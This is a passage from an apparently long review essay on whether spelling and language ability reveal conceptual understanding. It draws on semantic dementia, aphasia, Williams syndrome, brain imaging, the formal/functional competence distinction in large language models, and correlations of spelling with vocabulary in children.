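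Patterson and colleagues gave 14 patients six tasks. The patients read words aloud, spelled dictated words and put verbs into the past tense. They picked the real word from pairs such as "gnome" and "nome", and the real object from pairs of drawings, such as an elephant with its own ears and an elephant with a monkey's ears. They also looked at a drawing for five seconds, counted to fifteen, and drew it from memory. The diagnostic criteria the researchers list for these patients cover vocabulary, general knowledge and brain scans, but not reading or spelling.

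Each task included both typical and atypical items. Most animals have small ears, so an elephant is atypical, just as "gnome" is an atypical spelling of its sound. The researchers predicted that patients would do worst on items that were both atypical and unfamiliar, and that their errors would make those items more typical, such as drawing a camel without its hump or writing "yacht" as "yot".

All 84 scores for the less familiar atypical items, one for each patient on each task, were below the normal range. The patients did much better on familiar, typical items, so they understood what the tasks required. Most also did well on tests of non-verbal reasoning, visual perception and short-term memory, which makes a general mental decline an unlikely explanation. The errors also went in the predicted direction. When the invented word in the word-choice task looked more typical than the real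 one, the patients with the most severe loss picked the invented word more often than they would have by guessing. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming* mentions that such patients may choose "yot" over "yacht" as the real word, so they can fail to recognise the correct spelling as well as to produce it.

Patterson and colleagues also measured how much meaning each patient had lost. They combined scores from naming 64 drawings, finding a named object among ten pictures from the same category, and matching pictures that belong together into a single score. They put this score and the six scores for atypical items into a factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie a set of correlated scores. A single dimension accounted for 87% of the variance.

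That figure comes from seven measures of only 14 people, and it shows that the scores fall together but not why. A disease that spread through several separate brain areas at a steady pace could also produce a single dimension of severity. The kind of error is better evidence, because there is no obvious reason why separate injuries would make patients remove both the hump from a camel and the *ch* from "yacht".

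### The spelling results on their own

The spelling test had 36 one-syllable words, half of them irregular. Patients repeated each word before writing it, to show that they had heard it correctly. They scored lower on irregular words and on less common words, and irregularity lowered scores more when the word was also less common (p = 0.008 for the interaction). For less common irregular words, patients were substantially more likely to write a phonologically plausible misspelling than the correct spelling. Other errors were no more frequent in irregular words than in regular ones. Damage to the graphemic buffer would instead have produced missing and swapped letters in all kinds of words.

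Eight of the 14 patients spelled irregular words almost exactly as well as their semantic scores predicted, and nobody did much better than predicted. The clear exception was JP, who had lost the least meaning of anyone in the group. He could name 49 of the 64 drawings and point to the right picture for 63 of the 64 names, but he spelled irregular words significantly worse than predicted. Judging JP's understanding by his spelling would have greatly overestimated how much he had lost.

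JP may have relied on meaning more than most people do when they spell, or the disease may have damaged his stored spellings directly. He may also never have been a good speller. The test had only 18 irregular words, so each was worth more than five percentage points, and a few words he had never learned would lower his score considerably.

The spelling result is not a fully independent confirmation of the earlier study by Graham and colleagues. The two teams shared members, and Patterson and colleagues used the earlier study's data from 24 healthy people for comparison.

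### Whether patients misspell the words they no longer understand

Cappelletti, Kopelman and Butterworth (2002), in *Why Semantic Dementia Drives You to the Dogs*, criticised the group studies of reading, including the one by Graham and colleagues, for measuring comprehension with general tests that used different words from the reading tests. As a result, nobody knew whether a patient who misread a word had also lost its meaning. The spelling results have the same gap. If a patient understands ten words out of twenty and spells ten correctly, he could be spelling the ten he understands or the ten he doesn't, and his total scores would be the same.

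*Is surface dysgraphia tied to semantic impairment?* (2002) reports on one patient, MK, who had semantic dementia and surface dysgraphia. The researchers sorted concepts by whether she still knew them, had partly lost them or had lost them completely. Her spelling errors correlated highly with her comprehension of the words, and the researchers concluded that surface dysgraphia is directly linked to the breakdown of semantic memory.

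This correlation is better evidence for inferring meaning from spelling, because it links the misspelling of a particular word to the loss of that word's meaning. But word frequency could explain part of it. Patients tend to keep the meanings of common words longest, and they have also had the most practice spelling those words. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare equally common words, some that the patient still understands and some that the patient doesn't.

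Cappelletti and colleagues studied IH, a former banker with semantic dementia. He could not define any of the 73 words in one test and matched only 22% of names to the right pictures, but his understanding of numbers was almost intact. He could write "three" but not "tree", "ten" but not "then", and "second" but not "station". When shown 20 numbers in digits, he wrote all of them correctly as words.

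IH didn't have surface dysgraphia by then, because he could no longer convert between letters and sounds either. He had read 98% of a set of invented words correctly in 1996, but only 12% in 1999. Someone with surface dysgraphia could have sounded out "tree", but IH depended on meaning even for regular words and failed wherever the meaning was gone.

Cappelletti and colleagues concluded that meaning is sufficient for correct spelling. The case also challenges the idea of a direct path from a word's sound to its spelling, because IH should have been able to use that path to write "tree". He may have lost the path as the disease spread. Practice might also explain some of the difference, because number words are a small set and a banker uses them constantly.

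### How meaning could hold a spelling together

Karalyn Patterson and John Hodges proposed in 1992 that meaning acts as a kind of glue for the parts of a word. For example, many English words spell the vowel in "yacht" with *o* and end in a plain *t*, so the sound of the word strongly suggests "yot". Hardly any other word spells that vowel *ach*. A writer who knows what a yacht is can also draw on the meaning, which is associated with the word's particular letters. That extra support can be enough to produce the unusual spelling. If the meaning fades, the writer uses the typical letters instead.

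On this account, meaning should matter less for common irregular words such as "said", because people have written them so often that the link from sound to letters is strong by itself. It should matter least for regular words, where sound already suggests the right letters. Patterson and colleagues found this pattern.

Most of the computer simulations concern reading. In 1996 David Plaut and colleagues trained a network to turn written one-syllable words into sounds. It could learn to pronounce irregular words without help from meaning. But when they gave it extra input during training, as a stand-in for meaning, it came to rely on this input for rare irregular words, and reducing the input then produced surface dyslexia.

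Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2007), in *SD-Squared*, trained five versions of this network with different amounts of the extra input, then reduced that input to simulate semantic dementia. The versions that had relied on it most tended to read worse than expected, and the version that had relied on it least tended to read better than expected. The researchers compared the results with 100 sets of reading scores from 51 patients. The patients' semantic scores explained half of the variance in their reading of rare irregular words and 26% of the variance for regular words.

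The simulation is weaker evidence about meaning than this close match might suggest, because the extra input contained no meanings. The strength of that input depended on how common each word was, so the simulation shows what happens when reading loses any extra support that favours common words. The network also produced pronunciations rather than spellings, and spelling may rely on sound and meaning in different proportions than reading aloud does.

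In *The role of semantics in reading and spelling*, Ward, Stott and Parkin (2000) tested the spelling as well as the reading of SA, a patient with semantic dementia who knew more about countries than about famous people or everyday objects. Using cues and primes, they found that he could draw on partial knowledge of a word's meaning to narrow down its spelling. They took this as support for the summation hypothesis, in which meaning and sound together select a stored spelling. The glue account also allows partial meaning to help, though it doesn't require a separate stored spelling for each word. Both accounts predict that a patient may spell a word correctly after forgetting much of what it means.

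### Common cause or coincident damage

The psychologist Max Coltheart and others think that semantic dementia damages spelling and meaning separately. If stored spellings depend on tissue close to where the disease begins, patients will usually lose both spellings and meanings as it spreads, even if neither depends on the other. Misspellings would still be a sign that a patient with semantic dementia may be losing meanings, but not in a person whose disease or injury affected only stored spellings.

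Coltheart's theory of reading, the dual-route cascaded model, includes a direct link from a word's stored written form to its stored pronunciation. Playfoot, Billington and Tree (2018), in *Reading and visual word recognition ability in Semantic Dementia*, describe how Coltheart and colleagues used the model to simulate the reading of patients from the *SD-Squared* study. They deleted some of the rarest words from the model's store, along with some of the least-used rules for converting letters to sounds. By adjusting how much of each they deleted, they closely matched the reading of every patient they simulated, without including word meanings in the simulation.

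The simulation shows that surface dyslexia can result from losing stored words alone. It doesn't explain why patients who know less about words and objects should also have lost more stored words. Coltheart's answer is that the damaged brain areas are close together.

Patterson and colleagues replied that proximity can't plausibly explain all six of their tasks. Drawing from memory probably depends on areas towards the back of the right hemisphere or in the frontal lobes, far from those that store written words. They also asked why no patient had phonological dyslexia instead, if unrelated damage caused the reading problem.

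These arguments are stronger for the six tasks together than for spelling alone. Patterson and colleagues accept that damage might spread backwards from the front of the left temporal lobe into a region that handles written words. *Writing Abilities in Primary Progressive Aphasia* (Esposito, Conca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a brain-scan study in which patients who made more errors on irregular words had thinner cortex in the left temporal pole, where semantic dementia typically begins, and in the fusiform gyrus, which researchers associate with stored spellings. *Patterns of Dysgraphia in Primary Progressive Aphasia Compared to Post-Stroke Aphasia* (Faria, Crinion and colleagues, 2013) linked damage in one set of left-hemisphere regions to problems in reaching both word forms and meanings. Both results fit either explanation, the loss of meaning or damage to the region that handles written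 words.

Magnetic stimulation avoids the problem of a spreading disease because it briefly disrupts a chosen area. *The Role of the Anterior Temporal Lobe in Reading* cites two experiments in which stimulating the front of the left temporal lobe affected how people read irregular words. In one, the effect was strong in people who relied more on meaning when they read. This favours a common cause, but the evidence is about reading, not spelling. It also doesn't show that the error is specific to that area, and *The reading brain* notes that damage elsewhere can cause surface dyslexia too.

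### Patients who read words they don't understand

Coltheart holds that a single patient who has lost word meanings but still performs normally on irregular words is enough to refute the common-cause account. Several such patients exist, but nearly all the evidence concerns reading. The best known is WLP, whom Schwartz and colleagues described in 1980. She clearly had a semantic impairment but read common irregular words normally. The researchers didn't systematically test her on rare ones, which patients usually lose first. Some years later, when she had lost many more word meanings, she was misreading common irregular words.

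A Spanish-speaking patient, M.B., is a harder case. Spanish spelling predicts pronunciation so well that Wilson and Martínez-Cuitiño (2012), in *Semantic Dementia without Surface Dyslexia in Spanish*, used irregular words borrowed from other languages. M.B. read these words correctly despite severely impaired understanding of them. The study tested comprehension and reading on the same words, so the criticism that Cappelletti and colleagues made of the group studies does not apply. M.B. might still have had some faint knowledge of the words, which could be enough to read them correctly under the summation hypothesis.

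Lambon Ralph, Ellis and Franklin (1995) reported a similar patient with Alzheimer's disease in *Semantic Loss without Surface Dyslexia*. The patient had a severe semantic impairment but read aloud almost without error, even words that were rare, irregular and abstract. Patterson and colleagues, including Lambon Ralph, later gave less weight to such cases because multiple-choice tests of meaning can exaggerate semantic loss in Alzheimer's disease. Patients may fail these tests because they can't keep track of the choices.

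*Slowly Progressive Alexia* describes the opposite order, in a man who had trouble reading irregular words before he developed the naming problems of semantic dementia. He consistently understood only the words that he read correctly, so on this measure his reading and comprehension still matched word by word, even though the order of his symptoms might suggest that the reading problem had a separate cause.

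Patterson and colleagues argue that some apparent exceptions result from short or easy tests. In Lorraine Tyler and colleagues' study of past-tense verbs, two of four patients with semantic dementia got all 22 irregular verbs right. Three of the four had also taken part in the six-task study, which used 50 irregular verbs and found impairments. On the nine verbs that both studies used, each patient's two scores differed by at most one. The studies measured the same ability, but the longer test included more of the difficult verbs.

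They accept that a few exceptions are real, and explain them as the scatter found in any relationship between two abilities. If the scatter roughly follows a normal distribution, a few patients will be far out in the tail, and some of those may perform within the normal range despite having lost a good deal of meaning. They think that concentrating on these patients leaves most of the evidence unexplained.

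This reply answers the claim that one exception settles the matter, but it requires an explanation of why people differ. Woollams and colleagues suggest that people come to rely on meaning to different degrees as they learn to read. If so, someone who relied on it very little would still read irregular words correctly until late in the disease. Three of their 51 patients had a moderate semantic impairment but read irregular words normally when first tested, and all three later developed surface dyslexia.

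Playfoot and colleagues object that this explanation can't be tested by examining patients once, because nobody measured how much they relied on meaning before their illness. Any mismatch between reading and meaning can then be attributed to individual differences. They followed two patients over time and found little evidence that reading of irregular words declined in step with meaning. Brain scans suggested that the reading problem depended on damage to particular areas, including the inferior temporal cortex. Two patients can't outweigh 51, but they show that a strong correlation across a group may not hold within each person.

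None of these patients shows that someone with semantic dementia can still spell irregular words after losing their meanings. In 2006, Patterson and colleagues knew of no convincing case, though they accepted that one might be found. We can't assume that M.B. could have written the borrowed words from dictation, because spelling "yacht" requires remembering letters that the sound doesn't suggest, while a reader can see the letters and has to find the pronunciation. The reading cases weaken the general claim that irregular words depend on meaning, but do little to weaken the evidence about spelling.

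### The same misspellings in other diseases

Losing a word's meaning may cause people to misspell it, but a misspelling alone doesn't show that this was the cause. *Spelling via semantics and phonology* (2003) compared young adults, healthy older adults, people with early Alzheimer's disease and four people with a primary semantic impairment. Some of the test words were homophones, such as "plain" and "plane". A person can choose between the two spellings by following the usual relation between sounds and letters, or by picking the more common word.

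The people with a semantic impairment favoured the sound-based choice most strongly, as expected if they could no longer use the meaning. Healthy young adults also favoured it, though less strongly, so a sound-based choice alone doesn't show a loss of meaning. Healthy older adults and people with Alzheimer's disease relied more on the dominant word.

The two patient groups performed much more alike on words that don't sound the same as another word. Both often made errors such as "plad" for "plaid". The researchers proposed that people with a semantic impairment made these errors because their knowledge of meanings had broken down, whereas people with Alzheimer's disease had trouble with attention and failed to choose the right spelling over the more typical one. If so, someone who writes "plad" may still know what plaid is. The contrast on "plain" and "plane" supports the researchers' explanation,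 but it is far from settled because the semantic group had only four people.

Other variants of primary progressive aphasia produce different mixtures of errors. Esposito and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of writing in these diseases. People with the non-fluent variant, who speak with effort or in simplified grammar, generally spell real words about as well as healthy people. Their misspellings tend not to sound like the intended word, as in "sumree" for "summer". These errors seem to come from difficulty handling sounds and letters, and don't suggest that the person has forgotten what the word means.

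The logopenic variant affects word-finding and short-term memory for speech. Patients with this variant misspell regular, irregular and invented words, and only some of their errors sound right when read aloud. On average, they have less trouble with irregular words than patients with the semantic variant. Phonologically plausible errors are thus more typical of people who are losing meaning, but they also occur in people who mainly struggle to find words or keep their sounds in mind. Esposito and colleagues caution that the variants are hard to compare precisely because the studies use different tests and define errors differently.

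In Italian, where sound predicts spelling well, a patient who loses a word's meaning may still spell it correctly. A perfect dictation test would therefore be poor evidence that an Italian patient understood the words. Esposito and colleagues warn that doctors who look for surface dysgraphia could miss the semantic variant in speakers of such languages.

Posterior cortical atrophy can also cause misspellings that sound right. This disease, usually a form of Alzheimer's, mainly damages the visual areas at the back of the brain. In *The Heterogeneity of Reading and Spelling Deficits in Posterior Cortical Atrophy*, Watson, Quimby and colleagues (2025) examined 23 patients, and they rated all of them as having no difficulty understanding single words. Seventeen completed a standard test of 12 dictated words and spelled an average of 10.2 correctly. Five made no errors and six made one, most often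 on "yacht". The other six had marked difficulty, with errors such as "rane" for "reign" and "quire" for "choir".

Poor eyesight or handwriting can't account for all of these errors. One man switched to spelling aloud because he had trouble forming letters, and he still gave "rane" for "reign". Watson and colleagues suggest that the disease makes stored spellings harder to retrieve, so patients fall back on converting sounds to letters. The patients' scores were not significantly related to the overall severity of their dementia or of their language problems.

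The evidence that these patients understood the words they misspelled is indirect. Clinicians rated comprehension on a scale from normal to severely impaired, and a patient with a slightly vague idea of what "reign" means could still be rated normal. The study also had no healthy comparison group, and many healthy adults misspell "yacht". But the clinicians would have easily noticed a broad loss of meaning like that in semantic dementia, so that probably isn't why these patients wrote "rane" for "reign".

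## Aphasia and brain imaging: language and understanding coming apart

Someone who has lost only the ability to spell can still speak, listen and read. Global aphasia, the most severe loss of language after brain damage, leaves people with almost no ability to do any of these. If skill with language were a good guide to understanding in general, people with global aphasia would also fail at arithmetic, logic and working out what others believe. Researchers have tested this with tasks that need few or no words.

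### Reasoning in people who have lost grammar

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men still knew many single words but could not use grammar to work out who did what to whom. None of them did better than guessing when they heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man.

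Some arithmetic also depends on order. A person who ignores order will give the same answer to 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. Brackets resemble a clause inside a sentence. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. Varley and colleagues gave the men both kinds of problem along with ordinary sums.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
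| Matching spoken words to pictures (out of 66; guessing gives 16.5) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Naming pictures in writing (out of 60) | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Spoken sentences with reversible roles (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
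| Subtraction in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Of the men's 52 errors on the bracket problems, only seven came from working left to right. S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical skills, scored lowest on multiplication and division, so the results don't depend on unusual mathematical training.

Varley and colleagues argue that the men were not calculating silently in number words, because anyone using such unreliable words would have made many more mistakes. S.A. could turn spoken numbers between 20 and 100 into digits only 46% of the time, and S.O. could write the right word for a quantity up to 20 only 14% of the time. All three men handled digits well, which was apparently enough for them to calculate.

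S.A. also did well on logic problems about twenty years later. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested him at 78 and G.S., a 50-year-old man who also had severe aphasia. The men saw one list of numbers become another, such as [5, 7] becoming [7, 5, 7], and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from 40 healthy people of similar age, although comparing one person with a group can detect only a large difference.

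Their results on a standard pattern test are more convincing. Each problem showed a set of shapes with one missing, and the men had to pick the missing one from five options. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. It's hard to see how either could have had a hidden impairment in this kind of reasoning.

Other patients have kept theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. In a typical false-belief test, someone puts keys in a drawer and leaves, another person moves them, and the patient has to predict where the first person will look. Some psychologists think that children learn to do this through sentences that put one clause inside another, such as "She thinks that the keys are in the drawer". In *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient*, Apperly,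 Samson and colleagues (2006) showed that their patient, PH, had trouble with these sentences but scored almost perfectly on false-belief tests. PH could also reason about one person's beliefs about another's. Two earlier patients with severe loss of grammar had passed the simpler kind of test, and Varley and Siegal found in 2000 that one such patient could also reason about causes.

Fedorenko and Varley (2016), in *Language and thought are not the same thing*, add that people with global aphasia can appreciate music and find their way around. The evidence comes from very few people, and some of them, especially S.A., appear in several studies. But one person who reasons well without grammar is enough to refute the claim that reasoning always requires grammar.

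### How often reasoning survives

A few striking cases can't show how often language and reasoning fail together. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes a study by Van Mourik and colleagues of 17 people with global aphasia, who fell into three groups. One group kept nearly all their other mental abilities. Another had trouble with attention and with recognising sights and sounds. The last had such severe problems that rehabilitation was impossible. The diagnosis of global aphasia alone was not enough to tell which group a patient belonged to.

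Other researchers have found a closer connection. Juliana Baldo and colleagues gave stroke patients a card-sorting test, in which they had to work out the sorting rule, and a test in which they had to complete patterns. According to *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, patients with worse comprehension and naming did worse on both tests. In a larger group, people with aphasia had particular trouble with patterns that required combining several relations rather than just matching shapes by eye.

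Kean and colleagues attribute such correlations to the brain's blood supply and layout. The areas for language lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, and a stroke often damages both. The same dispute arises over semantic dementia, where a single disease might damage meanings and stored spellings separately. If Kean and colleagues are right, losing language doesn't cause poor reasoning, but stroke patients who lose language are still more likely to reason poorly.

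Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, also question whether patients like S.A. had really lost language. They reserve "severe aphasia" for people who can't produce meaningful language or match even single words to pictures. These patients did badly on the study's reasoning tests, while patients who had mainly lost grammar did relatively well. Baldo and colleagues suggest that the second group may have kept some inner speech, or silent talking to oneself.

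This objection weakens the conclusion but doesn't refute it. S.A., S.O. and P.R. matched about nine in ten spoken words to the right pictures, so their arithmetic is good evidence that people can calculate without grammar, but much weaker evidence that they can calculate without words. But people who can't match a word to a picture may have lost some knowledge of the thing pictured, or may not understand the test, so their poor reasoning could have causes other than the loss of language.

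### Repeating and correcting speech without understanding it

People with transcortical sensory aphasia have the opposite problem. They understand speech poorly but can still repeat it. According to *Language and language disorders*, the damage is typically near Wernicke's area, a region towards the back of the left temporal lobe that doctors have long associated with comprehension. People with mixed transcortical aphasia have the same pattern and also say little of their own accord.

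The neurologist Kurt Goldstein explained the mixed form as an "isolation of speech area". *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression* describes this as damage that surrounds the language areas, leaving them intact but disconnecting them from the rest of the cortex. The person can then take in and produce speech without connecting it to what they know.

Norman Geschwind and colleagues described the best-known case in 1968. After carbon monoxide poisoning, a young woman showed no sign of understanding speech and said nothing of her own, but she echoed what people said to her, completed familiar phrases and learned new songs. After she died, the researchers found that her speech areas had largely survived while much of the surrounding cortex had not. In 1976 Whitaker described a woman with dementia who also echoed sentences but corrected their grammatical mistakes.

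Whitaker's case is more informative about language. Most people can echo a short phrase in a language they don't know, so repetition alone shows little more than good hearing and control of the mouth. But the woman must have known some grammar to correct a mistake. Grammar can therefore still work, at least partly, in a person who shows no sign of understanding the sentence.

It's harder to know how much such patients understand in other ways. S.A. could show what he knew by writing numbers and pointing at shapes, but a patient who only echoes can't do either. Less severely affected patients may have kept their concepts and lost only the connection between them and speech. KW, for example, could repeat spoken words he didn't understand, but often understood the same words when they were written down.

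Goldstein's explanation, an isolated speech area, may explain some cases of echoing, but it can't explain all of them. *Preserved repetition in thalamic afasia* reports a patient who could still repeat words although a scan showed severely reduced activity across almost the whole left hemisphere. It also mentions patients whose damage included the language areas that, on Goldstein's explanation, should have survived.

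Intact repetition with poor comprehension also seems to be unusual among people who have trouble recognising sounds. *From Mimicry to Language* gives Poliva's count of published cases, in which 217 patients had lost both comprehension of sounds and repetition, and only eight had lost comprehension but could still repeat. A listener would usually be right to assume that someone who repeats a sentence accurately has understood it, though repetition doesn't guarantee this.

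### Williams syndrome and the claim of intact language

Researchers have also studied people born with genetic conditions, looking for fluent language without matching intelligence. Williams syndrome results from the loss of 26 to 28 genes from one copy of chromosome 7 and causes mild to moderate intellectual disability. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* (2026) gives an average IQ of around 60, with individual scores from 20 to 106. People with the syndrome have particular trouble with spatial tasks such as copying a pattern.

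An influential early study described three adolescents with Williams syndrome as having good language despite poor abilities elsewhere. Later research gave this some support. *Williams syndrome* cites a study of 43 schoolchildren in which researchers classified 84% as having fluent, articulate speech. In other studies, children with Williams syndrome had better speech than children with Down syndrome and told more engaging stories.

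*Oral language interventions can improve language outcomes in children with neurodevelopmental disorders* points out that language in Williams syndrome is a strength relative to the person's other abilities, but not necessarily within the normal range for their age. Someone with the syndrome can speak better than a child with Down syndrome, or much better than they draw, and still have trouble with language.

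The claim looked weaker once researchers tested more people, in more languages and at younger ages. *Explicit Oral Narrative Intervention for Students with Williams Syndrome* cites studies of Italian, French and Spanish speakers that challenged it. The paper also cites strong evidence that language and other abilities depend on each other in people with the syndrome. *Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* reports that babies with the syndrome start talking late. In one Japanese study, their first words came from about 22 months, compared with 9 to 12 months in typical development. *Pragmatic skills in people with Williams syndrome* lists problems with speech sounds, including unintelligible articulation.

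Researchers still disagree about how to describe the evidence. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, call the language of people with Williams syndrome "close to typical", and argue that the basic capacities for word meaning and sentence structure are intact even where testing finds subtle problems. This claim is more modest than the original one, and it is compatible with late first words, since a child may start late and still acquire both capacities. People with Williams syndrome have difficulty with some kinds of reasoning, but many of them understand a great deal of what they say.

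### What the language areas respond to

Studies of healthy people avoid the problem of brain damage that affects several abilities at once. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of brain cells. Researchers first find each person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of invented words. They then check how those areas respond during other tasks.

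The language areas that imaging studies find lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson describe them as a network that responds when people listen, read or watch sign language, and when they speak or write. It is "largely silent" during arithmetic, formal logic, demanding memory tasks and thinking about other people's beliefs. Reading computer code doesn't engage it much either, although code has a vocabulary and a grammar. The McGovern Institute's *To the brain, reading computer code is not the same* reports that code instead activates the "multiple demand network", which also responds to mathematics and crossword puzzles.

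Kean and colleagues tested logic in 29 healthy adults, with 17 to 23 of them doing each task. They compared finding a number rule with applying a known one, difficult patterns with easy ones, and hard logical arguments with easy ones. Both kinds of argument began with a rule such as "if a block is large, it can't be yellow." In an easy argument, people learned that the block was large and judged whether this meant it wasn't yellow. In a hard one, they learned that the block was yellow and judged whether this meant it wasn't large.

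Sentences raised activity in the language areas by 1.55 percentage points more than invented words did. Finding a rule raised it by 0.26 points more than applying one, a small but statistically significant effect. Difficult patterns and hard arguments had no significant effect on this activity, although people were slower and less accurate on them.

Easy and hard arguments both strongly activated the language areas, as expected when people read sentences. Harder deductions didn't add to this activity, but the comparison can't rule out a contribution from language that was common to both kinds of argument. The pattern task doesn't have this problem because it uses no sentences.

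A lack of activity on a scan also doesn't prove that an area did nothing. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI could miss brief use of the language areas. But patients whose language areas have been largely destroyed can't be relying on them, even briefly. The evidence from patients and the evidence from scans have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes a stronger case than either would alone.

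### Inner speech, learning and word meaning

These findings are surprising because many people feel that they think in words. In Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026), Fedorenko replies that a "non-trivial fraction" of people report no inner speech, so complex thought can't depend on it. This argument assumes that people describe their own minds accurately, but someone who reports no inner speech and reasons normally is at least a problem for the view that everyone needs inner speech to think.

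Another test is to have people reason and speak at the same time. If repeating words makes a reasoning task harder, the task may depend on language. Kean and colleagues object that any second task can be distracting, so researchers would need to show that a verbal task interferes more than an equally difficult non-verbal one. Repeating syllables may also occupy the brain areas that plan speech movements, rather than those that handle words and grammar.

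Some researchers still think that reasoning draws on language. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) looked for brain activity that occurred in native users of Japanese Sign Language both when they solved picture puzzles and when they watched signed stories. But any overlap in the frontal lobe is hard to interpret, because language areas there lie next to areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull objects to Fedorenko and colleagues on more philosophical grounds, arguing that language creates thoughts rather than expressing existing ones.

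Language may matter more while people are acquiring concepts than afterward. All the patients had used language normally for decades before their injuries, and S.A. may have learned arithmetic partly through words that he later lost. Varley and colleagues accept that number words may help children acquire number concepts, and that grammar might help them learn other systems with nested structure. Children have also done better on some problems about relations after adults gave them labels, such as "daddy" for the bigger of two objects and "baby" for the smaller.

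Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson reply with evidence from deaf children whose hearing parents don't know sign language. Some of these children spend years with little or no access to language. They can still learn mathematics, reason about causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Language therefore seems to help children learn concepts but isn't essential for many of them. The delays also mean that language difficulties may be better evidence of a gap in knowledge in a child than in an adult who has had a stroke.

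The separation between language and understanding is least clear for word meaning. The language areas respond more to real words than to invented ones, so they must do more than process grammar. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, describe the network as extending to the temporal pole, where semantic dementia typically begins. Damage there could therefore affect both a word and the knowledge behind it.

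*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that healthy people also use the language areas when they think about the meaning of events in pictures, with no words involved, but that S.A. and P.R. did not need those areas for the task. This qualifies the statement that the network is inactive when people think, and shows that activity in an area does not prove that a task depends on it. A healthy person might name the things in a picture out of habit, yet understand the picture just as well without naming them.

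### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) use this evidence to divide language skill into two kinds. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also requires other kinds of thinking. For example, someone who reads "Ann had three apples and ate one" needs formal competence to work out who ate what, and arithmetic to know that two apples are left.

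"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" concluded that the models had become surprisingly good at the formal side of language, but that their functional abilities were uneven and often depended on special training or additional software. It also warned against assuming that a system that writes well must think well, or that one that thinks badly must be bad at language. The strawberry argument involves a related mistake if it depends on treating a failure with the form of a word as a failure of thought.

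Their assessment of functional ability is out of date. It describes the models of early 2023, and models have since become far better at mathematics, programming and other kinds of reasoning. But the distinction doesn't depend on that assessment, because it concerns which abilities a task requires, not how well any particular model performs.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) makes the more basic criticism that the distinction itself needs more justification, because adults may use different brain mechanisms for language and thought even if the two developed together. It also questions whether models had mastered formal competence, since nobody had yet tested on a large scale whether they could tell possible human languages from impossible ones.

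Mahowald and colleagues suggested that a model might need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence, as the brain seems to have. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) tested whether current models have them. The researchers looked in five models for the "circuit" behind each of ten tasks, the smallest set of internal connections that could do the task. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional ones, which resembles the separation in the brain. But circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another, so the researchers found no clear equivalent of the brain's single language network.

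When the researchers tried using the circuit for one task to do another, the results separated formal tasks from functional ones, which is some evidence of a shared formal mechanism. The models may therefore have a looser division between the two than people do. But a model could reason well without being organised like a brain, so finding no language network would not show that it lacked understanding.

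Conceptual understanding, as defined here, falls partly under formal competence and partly under functional competence. The 2025 study counts the meanings of individual words as part of formal competence, along with grammar and word structure. So knowing that "yacht" refers to a kind of boat is formal, while working out that a yacht is no use in a desert is functional. Knowing how to spell "yacht" would also be formal, but AN's failure to write "kangaroo" while saying "boing, boing" shows that a person can have one kind of formal knowledge about a word without the other.

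## Dyslexia, hyperlexia and marking experiments: what poor spelling predicts and what readers assume

Most people who spell badly have no brain damage. Some are still learning, some have dyslexia, and some have never needed to write much. Researchers can test thousands of them and measure how closely spelling correlates with vocabulary, comprehension and intelligence.

### How closely spelling goes with other abilities

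The correlation coefficient is the usual measure of how closely two sets of scores are related. It is 0 if they have no linear relation and 1 if they rise together in an exact straight line. Treiman, Hulslander and colleagues (2024), in *On the relationship between word reading ability and spelling ability*, tested 1,116 children in Colorado aged 8 to 17. Spelling correlated at 0.56 with vocabulary, which an examiner measured by asking the children to define words aloud. A child got full marks for saying that a knife is "something you cut with" and half marks for "eat with it".

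Spelling and single-word reading correlated at 0.96 after the researchers combined two tests of each to reduce the effect of measurement error. Poor spelling therefore predicts poor word reading very well, and a small vocabulary much less well. About a third of the children had a history of reading difficulty, which may have made the correlations somewhat higher than in an ordinary school, although the average scores were close to the national norms.

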